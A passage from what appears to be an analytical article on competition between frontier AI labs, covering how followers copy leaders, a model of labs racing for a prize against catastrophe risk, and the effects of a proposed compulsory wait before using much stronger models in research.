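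Followers can also buy the leader's tools if the leader sells them. The leader can prevent this by withholding or restricting its best model, but that slows down only rivals without a good model of their own. OpenAI, for example, has little need for Claude to write its code because it can use its own models.

A lead widens if research speeds up more than copying does. If progress becomes three times as fast, a follower that now needs three months to reproduce an advance must do it in one to keep the lead from widening. AI can help the follower understand a method and write the code faster, but the follower still has to train a model, which takes longer with fewer chips. Faster copying therefore probably helps a lab with slightly less compute than the leader more than it helps one with a tenth as much.

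### Racing for a prize

Gan also uses the model to study how fast labs choose to move. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to put into research. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, but leaves less time for safety research and raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three labs. In the main scenario, each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

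A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard, a measure of the accumulated risk of catastrophe, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ measures how much arriving early helps (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. With three labs, this comes to 8.3 percentage points a month. Under a rule covering all the labs, a delay would be worthwhile for just 0.25 points, because one of them wins the prize however fast they go, and together they bear the whole risk.

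| How the labs decide | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, with a reward for speed | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separately, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Under one rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Under one rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A lab that slows down alone gives up its position and does little to reduce the risk. If one lab adopts the 0.06% research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the cautious lab would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. If it instead slowed to a 10% research share, it would finish ten months behind them with a 19% chance, and the risk would still be 68%.

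Gan assumes that labs put half their compute into research despite a 75% risk of catastrophe, then works out how valuable speed must be for this to make sense. This doesn't show how much a lead is really worth. In Gan's results for a 25% risk, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.12, because a smaller reward is enough to explain the same behaviour. A lab that simply thinks the risk is low might race hard for a prize that depends very little on arriving first.

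### What a compulsory wait would do

Support for slowing down has grown within the labs. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that more than 1,290 employees of frontier labs asked the US government in July 2026 to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Amodei had argued in June that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do.

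Commercial pressure discourages a lab from slowing down alone. Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It also says a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads. Mint says a market leader has an obvious interest in everyone else stopping, though it thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere.

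In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that labs should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The more the new model speeds up research, the more progress a lab loses by waiting. If the model makes research 1.4 times as fast, roughly what METR's pilot implies under Kwa's formula, a lab that waits 90 days loses a little over one month of ordinary progress. If it makes research three times as fast, the lab loses six months.

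The effect on the leader's position depends on what counts as "much stronger". Take a follower that is four months behind. If every lab must wait three months after reaching the new level, the leader starts using its model after three months and the follower after seven, so the lag stays at four months. If the rule applies only to a model much stronger than any other in existence, the follower can start using its model as soon as it catches up. The leader then has the new tool to itself for one month instead of four. A follower only two months behind could start using its model before the leader.

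A wait would hurt a lab that relies on its better model more than a lab that relies on its chips. In August, when new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, the computing power used for that work fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the drop. During a compulsory wait, a rich lab could likewise run more experiments with its older models, but a poorer lab that had just built the best model would lose its main advantage for three months.

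Labs not covered by the rule would gain from it. The best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, so one 90-day wait wouldn't put a Chinese lab in front. But the wait would apply again to each much stronger model, and American labs would lose more progress during each wait as the models became more useful for research. If the models tripled research speed, two waits would set the American labs back by a year of ordinary progress, which is more than the seven-month lag.
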